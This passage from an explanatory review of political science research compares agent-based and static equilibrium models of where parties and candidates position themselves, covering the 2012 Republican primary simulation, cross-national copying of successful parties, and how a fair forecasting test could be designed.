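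A later model applies Laver's framework to the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Eight candidates, whose starting positions come from real data, compete for 1,000 simulated voters on an economic and a cultural dimension. Each candidate acts as a Sticker, an Aggregator or a Hunter for 45 weekly rounds, and an algorithm searches for the combination of rules that best matches the opinion polls. In the best-matching combination, most of the candidates are Hunters, including the eventual nominee, Mitt Romney.

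The basic version misses the candidates' poll ratings by slightly less than 4 percentage points on average. It does badly between September and November 2011, when Rick Perry, Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich each surged and then collapsed. Letting candidates switch rules does not help much, because the simulated changes are too slow. Temporarily boosting a candidate's popularity reduces the average error by about 1.5 points. But the modellers chose which candidates to boost already knowing who had surged, so this method could not have forecast the surges.

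The modellers also compared this with a "static" version in which nobody moves. It did much worse, and it still did worse than the basic dynamic model when they added the popularity boosts. This suggests that moving candidates fit the polls better than fixed ones, but it does not count against static equilibrium theory, which can predict positions far from where candidates start. The modellers also had no weekly data on the candidates' real positions, so a candidate whose ratings rose because of a good debate could look like one who had moved to a better position. They say that their fitting procedure is not an out-of-sample test.

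### Do parties copy winners or react to defeat?

Researchers have also tested the rules directly. *Why Dominant Governing Parties Are Cross-Nationally Influential* describes earlier work by Böhmelt, Ezrow, Lehrer and Ward (2016), who found that parties respond to the left–right positions of foreign parties that have recently governed. The argument is that parties are unsure what will win votes and use others' success as a guide. The later article analyses 26 established democracies since 1977 and reports that parties learn most from foreign parties that clearly dominate their government, because their success is easiest to see.

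The European evidence supports the basic idea of copying, but not the exact copying that Tomlinson and colleagues study. It shows parties moving in the same direction as successful foreign parties. Some of this movement could happen without copying, if a recession or a war pushes parties in many countries the same way. Later research finds that parties copy members of their own party family more than others. A social democratic party that copies only other social democrats would not cross to the right, so such copying could preserve a gap between left and right however many candidates run.

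Ezrow, Böhmelt and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the foreign leader?*, argue that parties that follow successful foreign parties move closer to their own median voter and so gain votes. Such copying would not necessarily bring every party to the median. On Hanretty's scale, the largest parties stand about 0.75 units from the median voter, with roughly half on each side. A party 1.5 units from the median would move much closer to it by copying a successful party at 0.75 units, but a party only 0.2 units away would move farther from it.

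Evidence on how parties respond to defeat is mixed. Many adaptive models assume that winners keep their platforms and losers look for new ones. Adams, Clark, Ezrow and Glasgow studied eight Western European countries and reported in 2004 that parties moved when public opinion shifted clearly against them, but not in response to past election results. In 2009 Zeynep Somer-Topcu found that parties changed their policies more after losing votes, though the effect faded with time. The two findings may be compatible, because a party can make a larger change after a defeat without moving in a predictable direction. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's model assumes only that losers keep searching. Hunters must also reverse a move that cost them votes, and neither study shows that parties do this.

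### What a direct comparison would need

No known study tests a static equilibrium model and a dynamic model on the same held-out data. Existing studies use different countries, voters, measures and standards of success, so the fits they report are not comparable.

A direct test would give both models the same voters, with preferences estimated from surveys taken before the election being predicted. Researchers would choose in advance the parties' objectives, the decision rule and a way of selecting among equilibria. They would estimate any remaining settings from earlier elections and score the forecasts on the parties' positions as well as their votes. Since a mixed equilibrium or a random search predicts a range of positions, the score should increase with the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Both forecasts should also allow for measurement error.

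The test would have to account for the advantage of most dynamic models, which use the parties' positions at the previous election. Suppose a party moves from 0.9 to 0.8. A dynamic model that predicts 0.95 has the direction wrong but still comes closer than an equilibrium model that predicts 0.3, because parties rarely move far. A forecast of no change would be more accurate than both. Researchers could reduce the problem by also testing an equilibrium model in which parties move only part of the way to equilibrium at each election, with the fraction estimated from earlier data.

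Hanretty's statistical model would be another useful benchmark. It places the largest party to the left or right of the average voter with about equal probability, and tends to put smaller parties on the other side of the larger ones' average position. The model does not describe how parties make decisions, but its invented party systems are hard to tell from real ones. When Hanretty asked 22 conference attendees to do so, they were right in only 54.9 per cent of 154 guesses, which is not significantly better than chance. If a model of party strategy produces realistic-looking party systems but predicts positions no better than Hanretty's model, its account of strategy has not improved the forecast.

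The amount of data needed to choose between two models depends on how much their forecasts differ. If each position has an independent standard error of 0.2, a measured change has a standard error of 0.28. Suppose that one of the two models is correct, there is no other error, and their predicted changes differ by 0.2. About 22 observations would be enough to pick the right model 95 per cent of the time, but if the predictions differed by only 0.05, it would take about 350. Hanretty's data contain 2,406 party positions, so a test across many countries looks feasible, but a single country would rarely provide enough elections. Parties in the same election also react to one another, so a real test would need more observations than these estimates.
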